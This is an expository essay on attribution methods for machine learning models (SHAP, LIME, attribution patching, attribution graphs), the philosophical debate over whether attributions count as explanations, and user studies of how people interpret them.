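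Groups of words can still suggest what to investigate. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The model wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores. SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle. Rewriting the story without the familiar wording would test this.

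Butler and colleagues distinguish which combinations of inputs matter from how the model computes with them, and see their method as preparation for studying the latter.

### Attribution inside the network

Mathematically, the features in an attribution can be parts of the model as well as its inputs. Butler and colleagues also treated attention heads, which carry out attention in parallel within each layer, as features of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They switched off sets of heads and recorded how well the model answered history questions. Interactions between heads, especially within a layer, accounted for more of the effect in deeper layers. Using these interactions to choose which heads to remove left the model more accurate than using additive scores.

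In **activation patching**, researchers run a model on two prompts that differ in one detail, such as a name. They copy one attention head's activation from one run into the other and record how the output changes. This measures the head's effect directly, but it requires a separate run for each head.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a cheaper estimate:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂f/∂a

Here a is the activation in the current run and a′ is the one to be copied in. One backward pass gives the slopes for every part of the network. The estimate is the slope times the change in activation, as in gradient times input, with the second prompt as the comparison. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied this estimate to the connections between parts. Using two forward passes and one backward pass, the method recovered circuits (the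 subnetworks responsible for particular tasks) better on average than earlier automated methods.

Attribution patching has the same problem with saturation as the gradient. In the earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − a), it estimates no effect when a moves from 2 to 0, although the output falls by 1. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two ways attribution patching can make important parts look unimportant. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a variant that adds integrated gradients to make the circuits more faithful.

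*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the errors on 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five parts with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In one case, GPT-2's seventh most important head was ranked 27th because its estimated effect was 4.4 times too small.

Most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the change. Zhang and Wang correct for it by adding a curvature term, which for a single number is half the squared change times the second derivative. If f = a² and a goes from 1 to 2, the slope gives a change in f of 2 and the curvature term adds 1, for the correct total of 3. Using only the curvature of the patched neuron made the estimates worse, with errors above 750%.

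The correction moved the GPT-2 head up to 12th place. But the correction still depends on behaviour near the starting point, and on one task it raised the error from 22% to 47%. Repeating it in five small steps reduced the error to 18%. In the saturated example, one step still gives 0, while five steps give −0.8.

On fact-recall tasks, the improvements were small. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, five steps reduced the error only from 53% to 49%. With enough steps, integrating the gradient along the whole path should recover the true effect, by the completeness property. Yet on the task where one correction had backfired, Zhang and Wang report an error of 17% with 10 integration steps and 19% with about 40. So curvature probably isn't the only source of disagreement with activation patching. They also cite Méloux and colleagues (2026), who found that a related circuit-finding method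 gave unstable results when the prompts or settings changed.

### Attribution graphs

Patching measures the total effect that one part of a model has on the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic for drawing the steps between the prompt and one output token. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram whose arrows represent contributions from one internal unit to another.

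The researchers first train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. Few of its units are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can recognise, such as a particular word. Anthropic calls these units "features", but here they are internal quantities rather than parts of the input. The researchers then replace the MLPs with these units and fix two remaining sources of non-linearity, the attention weights and the divisors used in normalization, at the values they had for the prompt.

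With these held constant, the input to a unit is a sum:

input to unit t = sum over earlier units s of as · ws→t

Here a_s is the activity of unit s, and w is the combined weight of all the direct routes from s to t. Each term is the contribution on one arrow. As in the loan score, every contribution has its own term, so there is nothing to divide up by convention.

One graph shows how an 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Units for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed units that promote the right initial in the right position, and those feed a unit that promotes "DAG". An input attribution could have listed the three words, but it wouldn't have shown the intermediate step of promoting their initials.

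"National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the method leaves out. Fixing the attention weights gives all the credit to the information and none to the attention weight, like giving (0, 1) for the product function. The graph can therefore show what information moved between tokens, but not why the model moved it.

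The graph also describes a replacement for the model. When the researchers ran the largest replacement for the 18-layer model without fixing the attention weights, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. For each graph, they add the replacement's errors back in so that its output exactly matches the original's on that graph's prompt. The added errors appear as nodes with no incoming arrows, so the graph doesn't show where they came from. A replacement with the same output can still compute it differently, as the table and the counter illustrate.

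The graph for a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues typically remove nine tenths of the nodes, which loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced software for making these graphs for other models, describes them as "(partially)" revealing the steps a model took.

The best evidence that a graph describes the original model comes from intervening on that model. Ameisen and colleagues changed the activity of its units and checked whether other units and the output responded as the graph predicted. The responses generally matched the predictions in direction and pattern, with some deviations. For the parity counter, the equivalent test would be to flip the unit that a graph identifies as the running answer and see whether the final answer changes.

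## Whether an attribution is an explanation

The attribution for our loan applicant lists −20 for income and −60 for missed payments. Users of such lists call them explanations of the score, but a list of true facts about something doesn't always explain it. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1940s about what an explanation must contain, and Räz (2024) points out in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* that they still have no agreed theory. His working definition of an explanation is an answer to a question of the form "why is it the case that …?" The main accounts of explanation differ over what makes a good answer, and an attribution meets the standards of some accounts better than others.

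### Derivation from laws

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular facts, all of which must be true. If copper expands when heated, and someone heated this copper rod, it follows that the rod expanded.

The loan formula allows a deduction like this. The score is 500 + 2 × income − 30 × missed payments. The applicant earns 40 thousand and has missed three payments, so her score is 490. We can also get 490 by adding the attributions to the average score: 570 − 20 − 60 = 490. But that sum contains no law, since −20 and −60 apply only to this applicant. The sum is correct because the method derived those numbers from her score. Attributing the whole 80-point shortfall to income would also give 490.

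LIME produces a general formula, its surrogate, but the formula is false. For example, suppose the model computes x1 · x2 and the input is (1, 1). A surrogate fitted to copies of this input, with each feature either kept or set to 0, gives 3/4 at (1, 1). The model's true output is 1, so we can't deduce it from the surrogate.

Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argued in 2021 that a network's weights can serve as the laws in a deductive explanation, with the pixel values as the particular facts. Together these entail the label. A deduction with a billion premises is still a deduction, so in their view complexity doesn't make a network's outputs unexplainable.

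Páez disagrees in *Axe the X in XAI*. One of his objections is that nobody can verify the weights, because many different settings would fit the training data equally well. This seems mistaken, since anyone who has the trained network can read its weights from a file. His better objection is that Hempel did not count a summary of particular facts as a law, and a list of weights describes a single artefact built for a single purpose. The deduction would also be useless to people, who turned to attributions because they couldn't follow it.

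Hempel also allowed statistical laws, which make an event highly probable rather than certain. For a classifier, such a law could be that the network labels 98% of cat pictures "cat". Páez replies that this only restates how reliable the network is. It doesn't help us see how the network arrived at the label for this picture.

### Making a difference

In James Woodward's 2003 account, an explanation needs a generalization about how the outcome would change if someone intervened on the factors behind it. The generalization must be at least roughly true, and it must give the right outcome for the actual case and for at least one altered case with a different outcome.

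This account suits models well, because anyone who can run a model can alter its input. The table compares the product function with three linear formulas from earlier sections:

| Formula | At (1, 1) | At (0, 1) | At (0, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model, x1 · x2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP, 1/2 · x1 + 1/2 · x2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Gradient, x1 + x2 − 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| LIME with on/off copies, 1/2 · x1 + 1/2 · x2 − 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 |

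SHAP's formula meets Woodward's minimum because it gives the right outputs at (1, 1) and (0, 0), and those outputs differ. Any complete method with a single input as its baseline meets it the same way, provided the outputs at the input and the baseline differ. Even the absurd attribution of the whole loan shortfall to income meets it. But completeness guarantees the right answer only when all the features change to their baseline values together. If x1 alone drops to 0, SHAP's formula gives 1/2, while the model's output is 0.

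The gradient's formula is right for any change to one feature but wrong when both change. LIME's formula is off by 1/4 in every column, so whether it counts as an explanation depends on how much error we accept.

Because this account sets such a low minimum for what counts as an explanation, philosophers who hold it also grade explanations by depth. A generalization is deeper if it is more accurate, covers more cases or uses more abstract variables. "The output is the product of the two features" is deeper than any of the three linear formulas because it is exact for every input.

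Abstraction matters more for pictures. A saliency map is about the pixels of one photograph, but "this classifier tends to output 'horse' when there is a source tag in the corner" applies to many photographs, and the tag can consist of different pixels in each. No single map contained this fairly deep explanation. Lapuschkin and colleagues arrived at it by looking at maps and then cutting out and pasting the tag.

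Páez cites the philosopher Stefan Buijsman's related conclusion that an altered case helps only when it suggests a reasonable generalization. Suppose the lender accepts scores of 580 or more. If our applicant learns that she would have got the loan with an income of 85 thousand, she will probably infer that any higher income would also be enough. She is right about this formula, but the same inference could fail in a non-linear model. She can infer even less from the numbers −20 and −60, because they don't include the altered case or the formula.

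### Mechanisms

Other philosophers think that to explain something is to describe the mechanism that produces it. For Wesley Salmon, this meant tracing the physical processes that led to an event. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver wanted a description of the parts of a system and what each part does.

An attribution to input features can't meet this standard, because two programs that work differently, such as the table and the counter for three-bit parity, can have the same attribution. Attribution graphs come closer to meeting the standard.

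Páez doubts that a neural network has a mechanism at all, because its units exchange numbers, which are mathematical objects, not physical ones. The hardware is physical, but he sees no way to match its electronic events to the steps of the calculation. His standard seems too strict. We can explain a pocket calculator's wrong answers by a fault in how it carries digits, without mentioning its transistors. And when researchers change the activity of one unit and the output changes as they predicted, they have found a cause in Woodward's sense.

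### Why this rather than that

The question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can have different answers depending on which word we stress. Räz uses this example to show how a contrast narrows a question. If we ask why Adam, rather than somebody else, ate the apple, the answer may be that nobody else was there. If we ask why he ate the apple rather than the pie, the answer may be that he is watching his diet.

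An attribution can be read as a contrastive explanation of why the model gave this output rather than the baseline output. Kumar and colleagues suggested this reading for Shapley values, and it also fits Integrated Gradients. One prediction can have several correct attributions because each baseline corresponds to a different question.

It also means that an attribution can explain a different comparison from the one a person wants explained. Our applicant wants to know why the lender refused her rather than accepting her. With a cut-off of 580, the lender would also refuse someone with average features, who scores 570. The attributions of −20 and −60 therefore explain the difference between two scores that are both too low for acceptance.

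We could compare a rejected applicant with any of the many people the lender would accept. Comparing her with someone who earns 50 thousand, has missed no payments and scores 600 gives −20 for income and −90 for missed payments. Comparing her with someone who earns 85 thousand, has missed three payments and scores 580 gives −90 for income and nothing for missed payments. Both comparisons are correct, but missed payments matter only in the first.

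Räz describes a narrower question, limited to successful inputs that are close to the applicant's own. Somebody then has to decide what "close" means. In this formula, one fewer missed payment has the same effect as 15 thousand more in income, but the two may not be equally hard for her to achieve.

The mismatch between the question an attribution answers and the one people ask is larger for pictures. With a black baseline, an attribution addresses why a photograph gets a higher dog score than a black rectangle. People are more likely to ask why the classifier answered "dog" rather than "wolf", which compares two outputs for the same picture. No choice of baseline provides that comparison. Suppose the dog score is 5 × fur + 3 × collar and the wolf score is 5 × fur. Relative to a picture with neither, fur gets the largest attribution for the dog score. But explaining why the answer was "dog"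 rather than "wolf" means explaining the difference between the scores, which is 3 × collar and doesn't depend on fur.

Räz adds that people may want an explanation that contrasts models or sets of training data. If the lender retrains its model and the penalty for a missed payment falls from 30 points to 20, our applicant's score rises from 490 to 520. An attribution that varies only her record can't explain the rise, because her record hasn't changed.

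He also argues that some explanations need no contrast. When a model is a linear formula with a few variables, the formula and the applicant's record together explain her score without any comparison. Attribution methods need a baseline because of how they divide credit.

### Finding an explanation and testing it

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, found no neat pairing between the various methods and the philosophical accounts of explanation. A saliency map might help someone work out a mechanism or discover a law-like regularity, and a set of Shapley values could be as useful for either purpose. They don't think the output of such a method is typically an explanation by itself. People have to combine it with background knowledge to form a hypothesis, which may then explain something.

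They also argue that such a hypothesis must be testable. They compare untested ones with the "just so stories" that some evolutionary biologists tell about the usefulness of every trait. A good test favours a hypothesis over its rivals. To express this, they use a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a piece of evidence E, which the philosophers Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger developed:

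power = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

P(H | E) is the probability of the hypothesis H given the evidence E. The explanatory power of H is 1 when H explains E perfectly, 0 when H is irrelevant to E, and −1 when H would perfectly explain the absence of E.

For the horse classifier, let H be the hypothesis that it relies on the tag, and suppose the only rival is that it relies on fences, with both equally likely at first. Let E be the result that pasting a tag onto a picture of a car changes the answer to "horse". Suppose E has probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.05 if the rival is true. Then P(H | E) is about 0.95 and P(H | not E) is about 0.10, so the power is about 0.82. The answer did change to "horse", which strongly favours H. A bright patch on a saliency map would favour H much less if the map might have highlighted the tag anyway.

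### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". Páez quotes the passage, which states the first two steps below and leaves the others implicit:

1. If a surrogate gave the same output as the model for every input, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original.
2. If a surrogate doesn't do that, it is false for some inputs.
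3. A false account of how a model decides doesn't explain its decisions.
4. So no surrogate explains the decisions of a model that we still need.

Rudin concludes that people should use models simple enough to read, at least when the stakes are high. She denies that doing so always reduces accuracy. Boris Babic and colleagues made a similar objection in 2021, calling explanations of this kind "fool's gold" because they leave people with the false impression that they understand the model.

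A perfect surrogate would not necessarily be the same as the model. As the table and the counter show, it could match the model's output on every input and still give a false account of how the model decides. This supports Rudin's argument, because even perfect agreement wouldn't be enough to explain the model.

A surrogate that is wrong for some inputs may still be correct for the inputs a person asks about. For example, the formula x1 + x2 − 1 is a poor approximation of the product x1x2 at (0, 0), where it gives −1 instead of 0. But if someone starts from the input (1, 1) and asks what would happen if only x1 changed, the formula gives the right answer for any change.

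Rudin's argument also applies better to LIME than to gradients. A gradient correctly gives the model's slope at one point and isn't an approximate copy of the model. It is false only if someone takes it for an account of how the model decides. The same is true of an exact Shapley value, which is a correct average. Gradients and exact Shapley values can be uninformative or misleading, but the argument doesn't show that they are wrong.

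### Useful falsehoods

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that LIME's surrogates are false but argues that they can still explain. Scientists often explain things with deliberate falsehoods, known as idealizations. The ideal gas law treats a gas as molecules that don't interact, although real molecules do. A model of how vampire bats evolved to share food assumes that the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. People still learn something about real gases and bats from these idealizations.

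Fleisher adopts the view that an explanation is information about causal patterns, which are regularities that can have exceptions. On this view, a person understands a decision if she accepts such an explanation and can use it. He argues that LIME can supply this information, and that its surrogates share three benefits with good scientific idealizations. They are simple, they mark what doesn't matter, and they focus on the pattern of interest.

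LIME's surrogates are simple, but so are many worthless formulas, as Fleisher admits. The further claim that the surrogates show what doesn't matter is more doubtful. The ideal gas law sets molecular interactions to zero, from which a physicist can infer that they are unimportant under ordinary conditions. Fleisher thinks that we can make the same inference about the parts of a picture that LIME greys out. But a feature that LIME leaves out may still matter. LIME may omit a patch only because the user asked for at most K patches and this one ranked just below the cutoff. With tabular data, a coefficient can be zero because of where the bins happen to fall.

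Fleisher also says that LIME focuses on small changes to the input, the ones a loan applicant is most likely to be able to make. The variant that adds a little noise to each feature does this, but the default program for tabular data does not, because it is hardly local.

These problems concern the program that people actually use, while Fleisher's claim is about what is possible in principle. He concedes that successful uses may be rare now, because methods disagree and people can manipulate them. His reply still defeats Rudin's argument in its general form, since the gas law is false and still explains. But anyone assessing a particular surrogate has to find out whether its falsehoods are harmless.

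### Separating idealization from deception

*SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) addresses this problem. Its example of a bad idealization is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution from 2021. To save computing time, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much farther. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the assumption was later dropped. The ideal gas law also rests on a deliberate falsehood, but it is a good idealization, so we can't tell good idealizations from bad ones by checking whether they are literally true.

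Sullivan asks what purpose an explanation serves, what kind of idealization it involves, whether it passes a test suited to that kind, and whether the people who see it understand its limits. For feature-importance methods such as LIME and SHAP, she takes as a working hypothesis that they aim at what the philosopher Michael Strevens describes as minimalist idealization. This allows a model to distort only the factors that make no difference to the outcome. She offers three possible tests:

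- **Map:** the surrogate gives the same output as the model for every input.
- **Elimination:** removing any of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the decision unchanged.
- **Prob:** one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold.

She finds that the leading methods fail. On the map test, she cites a study in which the best method approached only 85% agreement with the model, and LIME often did worse. Some methods would pass at a threshold of 80%, but she thinks this may be too low if the explanation is meant to identify causes. She knows of no experiment that measures elimination, but Slack and colleagues managed to fool LIME and SHAP, which she takes as a sign that the methods don't reliably pass.

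She also finds a problem with the purpose of these methods. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to help people decide whether to trust a model, but trust can mean different things. A patient may trust a doctor without understanding the diagnosis, while an engineer may need to understand a model before trusting it. An explanation that supports one kind of trust may not support the other.

We can apply the elimination test by hand to the small table that Létoffé and colleagues used to argue against Shapley values. At (1, 1) the output is 1, and SHAP gives 0 to x1 and 1/4 to x2. Changing x1 to 0 raises the output to 3/2, so SHAP fails the test. Changing x2 to 0 leaves the output at 1.

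A method can also pass the test because it treats no feature as irrelevant. For the product at (1, 1), SHAP gives both features 1/2, so there is nothing to remove. Shapley values are seldom exactly zero in practice, so the test shows little until the tester chooses a cut-off below which a feature counts as irrelevant. The tester also has to choose how to "remove" a feature, and that choice can change the result.

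### How a defender could reply

A defender of LIME could point out that the ideal gas law would fail the map test too. It gives the wrong pressure for very dense gases, but physicists still use it because they know where it works. A fairer test would require agreement only within a stated range of inputs. A user can measure LIME's fit on altered copies of the input, although few explanations come with a clear statement of where they hold.

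The evidence on elimination is also indirect, since it comes from models that people built to deceive. For ordinary networks, Srinivas and Fleuret's pixel-replacement test of gradient maps comes close to a direct test. But it measures an average over many pictures, while elimination has to hold for each decision. Its results also depended so much on how the networks were trained that they don't vindicate gradient maps in general.

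Sullivan herself suggests another solution, which is to use several methods together. Chemists use two models of chemical bonds that make incompatible assumptions, and each captures something the other misses. Using several methods could also make manipulation harder. An attack designed for LIME didn't work on SHAP, although an attack designed for SHAP did affect LIME. But Sullivan warns that nobody has a rule for weighing methods that conflict, and that several explanations at once may confuse users. Chemists also know what each of their models is good for, while many people choose attribution methods by habit.

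Sullivan presents her evaluation as limited, and a method that fails as a minimalist idealization may still succeed as another kind. But her analysis puts the burden of proof on those who defend these methods as explanations. They can't just point out that science is full of useful falsehoods, because the Dutch nitrogen model was also a falsehood that someone expected to be useful.

### Understanding instead of explanation

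Páez finds that none of the traditional accounts of explanation fits what researchers produce. He would stop arguing about the word and proposes the label "understandable AI" instead. He cares most about whether people end up understanding the model, which he judges by whether they can correctly infer how its output would change in other circumstances, or can repair, improve or even exploit it.

Páez thinks attributions do poorly by this standard. They show users which features were relevant to a prediction but not why, so they seem of limited use to anyone except developers. He prefers surrogates that cover the whole model, such as a small decision tree whose branches a person can follow to see what would have happened in other cases. He accepts that these surrogates are false but considers them "true enough", in the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase.

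One of his main examples, a set of short if-then rules for predicting strokes, supports Rudin instead. The rules were about as accurate as several less readable models. But they predict strokes directly from patients' data, so they replace an opaque model, as Rudin recommends, rather than describing one. She also helped develop them.

A surrogate for the whole model can also mislead individuals. If a tree agrees with the lender's model for 85% of applicants, the other 15% get an account of a decision that the model didn't make. The tree could still be good enough for a regulator who wants to know roughly how the lender operates.

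Páez's change of wording doesn't solve the problem for SHAP or Integrated Gradients. He wants people to be able to infer how the model would behave, and the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows that scores from these methods can't guarantee that ability. His proposal does make the dispute easier to settle, because we can measure what people can do with an attribution.

### Reasons for a decision

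A person refused a loan may want a justification more than a description of causes. Fleisher distinguishes justification as a kind of explanation that gives the moral reasons for treating someone in a certain way. It succeeds only if the stated reasons drove the decision and the person is in a position to understand them.

The philosopher John Zerilli has argued that we should explain a machine's decisions much as we explain a person's. When we ask a loan officer why she refused an application, we expect her to cite missed payments, not describe what her neurons were doing. If we accept that kind of answer from people, it seems unfair to demand a full account of a machine's calculation.

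An attribution resembles the answer a loan officer gives a refused applicant, because it lists what counted for and against the applicant. But it doesn't justify the decision. To justify refusing someone over missed payments, the lender would also have to say that people who miss payments are more likely to default, and that it is fair to refuse them for this reason.

The list may also not show which factors would have changed the decision. Our applicant has negative scores for both income and missed payments. If she had missed no payments, she would have scored 580 and got the loan. If she had earned the average income instead, she would have scored 510 and the lender would still have refused her. The score for income is correct, but it would be misleading to tell her that the lender refused her because she earns less than average.

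A loan officer can sincerely give reasons that had no influence on her decision. We can rerun a model's decision with one fact changed, which we can't do with hers, so it is reasonable to hold explanations of the model's decisions to a higher standard.

### Understanding the phenomenon

Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning’s Black Box Explanation Problems*, separates the immediate aim of explaining a model from the final aim that the explanation serves. The final aim may be to hold someone responsible for a bad hiring decision, or to get patients to accept the most reliable medical treatment. He cites a conference survey that offered attendees a choice between a human surgeon whose patients die 15% of the time and a robot surgeon that nobody could question, whose patients die 2% of the time. All but one chose the human. An explanation could save lives by making people more willing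 to choose the robot. But a persuasive false explanation could do the same, so acceptance can't be the measure of a good explanation.

Boge argues that in sciences other than computer science, the final aim is to understand the phenomenon, not the model. A model may predict a phenomenon very well without providing that understanding. DeepMind's network AlphaFold2 predicts the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences, but Boge and Mosig note that it doesn't supply the mechanism by which a protein folds.

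Boge describes two ways that explaining a model could help scientists. They might discover how the model makes its predictions and adopt the method themselves. Or they might find out which variables it has picked up on and build an understandable model of their own that matches its predictions.

Scientists can sometimes learn what a network computes without scoring any features. Boge and Mosig describe experiments in which particle physicists added quantities derived from physical laws to a network's training data. The network's performance hardly improved, but it collapsed when the physicists removed the information about these quantities from the data. This is good evidence that the network was already computing the quantities from the original data, although it doesn't show how.

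Attributions are harder to use when the aim is to understand the phenomenon, because an attribution can be right about the model and still mislead us about the world, as can happen with a suppressor such as the weight of the empty honey jar. To draw conclusions about the world from the model, a scientist needs evidence about how the two are connected, which the attribution doesn't contain.

### A map made without the model

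Can a program explain a classifier's label without ever running the classifier? Suppose a program finds the largest animal in any photograph and colours it in. A classifier labels one photograph "dog", and it does use the dog, since covering the dog changes the label and covering the background doesn't. The program colours in the dog, which is the region the classifier used.

If we take the coloured area to mean "the label depends on this region and not on the rest", the claim is true and correctly describes what would happen if someone covered either region. This meets Woodward's minimum, which doesn't depend on where a generalization came from. Rudin's argument doesn't exclude the map either, because the map isn't wrong about this picture. The map also passes Sullivan's elimination test, because removing the background doesn't change the decision.

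Fleisher reports that philosophers widely agree that understanding requires some justification. The viewer of this map has none, because the program's output isn't evidence about the classifier. But Fleisher's own sufficient condition for understanding doesn't include justification, so a viewer who accepts the claim and can use it would seem to meet the condition by luck. Fleisher could avoid this by requiring the viewer to have good reason to accept the explanation.

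On the contrastive account, attributions have a different fault. The program highlights the same region whether we ask why the classifier answered "dog" rather than "wolf" or "dog" rather than "sofa", but the two questions need different answers if a collar separates dogs from wolves and fur separates dogs from sofas.

The program's most serious fault is that it would still colour in the dog if we replaced the classifier with one that relies on the grass. The label might still be "dog", but the map would be wrong. Woodward's idea applies here too, with the classifier as the factor that someone changes and the map as the outcome. A map carries information about a classifier only if a relevant change to the classifier would have changed the map. Adebayo and colleagues' scrambling test checks this in an extreme case, and guided backpropagation failed it on ordinary photographs. The requirement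 also fits Páez's standard, because someone who relied on the program would predict the first classifier's behaviour correctly and the second's wrongly.

Boge and Mosig judge a hypothesis by how well it survives testing. A map that colours in the dog can suggest that the classifier uses the dog, and covering each region of the image in turn can confirm it. The evidence then comes from the experiment, and the map is no longer needed. On this view, an attribution method is worth running if the hypotheses it suggests survive testing more often than those from a program that has no access to the model. That may be hard on ordinary photographs, where colouring in the animal will often be right. A fair comparison would need photographs in which the classifier relies on something else, such as a tag in the corner.

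## What people come to understand from attributions

If understanding a model is an ability, as Páez holds, researchers can measure it. They can ask people to predict the model's output for a new input, notice when the model is wrong, or make decisions with its help, and compare the results with and without an attribution. Asking people whether they feel they understand the model doesn't measure this ability. Faithfulness tests can't replace these experiments, because a faithful list of scores doesn't help someone who misreads it.

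### Predicting a model's output

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's output. The 32 participants were students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The study used two classifiers, one that judged whether a film review was positive and one that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

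In one test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In the other test, they saw an input with the model's prediction and predicted the output for an altered version of that input, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

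LIME's display included the surrogate's prediction, so students could have read the answer from it if they were tested on the input being explained. Hase and Bansal therefore tested students only on other inputs. For the first test, they also chose inputs on which the model was right half the time, so a student who knew the correct answers but nothing about the model would score 50%.

On the census data, students' accuracy started at about 71%, and LIME raised it by 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20. On the film reviews, their accuracy started at about 63%, and LIME added only 1 point, well within the margin of error. Three other methods, and a combination of all four, brought no clear improvement on either kind of data, though one of the three, which shows a similar known example, helped students predict the outputs for altered inputs.

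The census result is evidence that an attribution can improve understanding, but it is based on only 179 answers from a few students. It is also the strongest of ten comparisons. If no method had any effect, at least one of ten independent comparisons would look this strong about 13% of the time.

One of the failures suggests why LIME helped less with text. The classifier rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but rated it as negative after "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" were replaced with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid". LIME had given the three original words weights below 0.04, against a constant of 0.91, so students had no reason to expect a change. LIME learns its weights for text by removing words, not by replacing them with others.

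The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model made its prediction. LIME got the highest average rating on both kinds of data, 5.4 for census records and 4.8 for reviews, although it hardly helped with the reviews. For reviews, Hase and Bansal estimate that a rating of 5 rather than 4 is associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The ratings may be modestly related to accuracy, but researchers can't use them in place of the test.

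### Data scientists reading SHAP plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 machine learning practitioners look for common problems in a model and its data. Five used SHAP plots, and the other six used plots of a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature.

The researchers had planted several of the problems. For example, they changed the recorded age to 38 for a tenth of the people who earned more than $50,000, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average. This made the model's predictions spike at 38. Only 4 of the 11 participants noticed anything wrong with this. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

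One SHAP user ran some tests on the data and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" The agreement should not have reassured the user, because the model had learned from the same faulty data. The user took a fact about the model as confirmation of a fact about people. SHAP did not fail here, since it was describing the model.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw plots in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident in the model than the others were, but considered it about as ready for use.

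Only 5.6% of participants accurately described what the score axis meant in a plot for a single prediction, and 55% didn't understand it at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions. These figures combine people who used SHAP with people who used the GAM. The SHAP users made more mistakes in reading the plots and found the work more demanding than the GAM users did.

In this survey, people who felt surer that they understood the plots tended to answer more questions about them correctly, with a correlation of 0.49. But the questions were about things like which feature was third most important, which someone can read off a plot without knowing what the scores mean.

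### Clinicians and wrong advice

Medical trials usually measure whether clinicians diagnose more accurately with an explanation. Their accuracy can rise because they understand the model better or because they follow it more often. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, each with two possible answers. A doctor who follows it in 85% of the cases where it is right and 30% of those where it is wrong gets 68 + 14 = 82 cases right. If a heatmap raises those rates to 95% and 50%, she gets 76 + 10 = 86 right, but she catches only 10 of the model's 20 errors instead of 14.

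In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised trial that looked at errors directly. They gave 457 clinicians in 13 US states descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician saw some predictions from an ordinary model and some from a deliberately biased one, and about half of the clinicians also saw image explanations. These were the changes from their unaided accuracy of 73%, in percentage points:

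| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 lost points, and the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so a moderate benefit remains possible. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* adds that the explanations highlighted irrelevant evidence, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but clinicians evidently made little use of this clue.

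A 2026 study of mammograms, led by Filippo Pesapane, had a more encouraging result. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* reports that six radiologists read 200 examinations three times, once unaided, once with a model's recommendation, and once with both the recommendation and a Grad-CAM map. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category. When radiologists saw a shifted recommendation before making their own judgement, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings without a map and 32 of 180 with one. The rate fell most among the least experienced, from 41.7% to 20.0%.

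The radiologists always saw the maps in the last round, so practice may explain part of the improvement, even though at least a month separated the rounds. If the researchers created the errors by shifting the recommendation after the model had run, the map still belonged to the original output, and its mismatch with the shifted recommendation could have warned the radiologists. That warning might be missing when a model makes its own mistake, because the map and the recommendation then come from the same mistake.

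Saliency maps may add little to people's accuracy even when a model's predictions improve it. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was about 7 of 875 readings and is not statistically significant.

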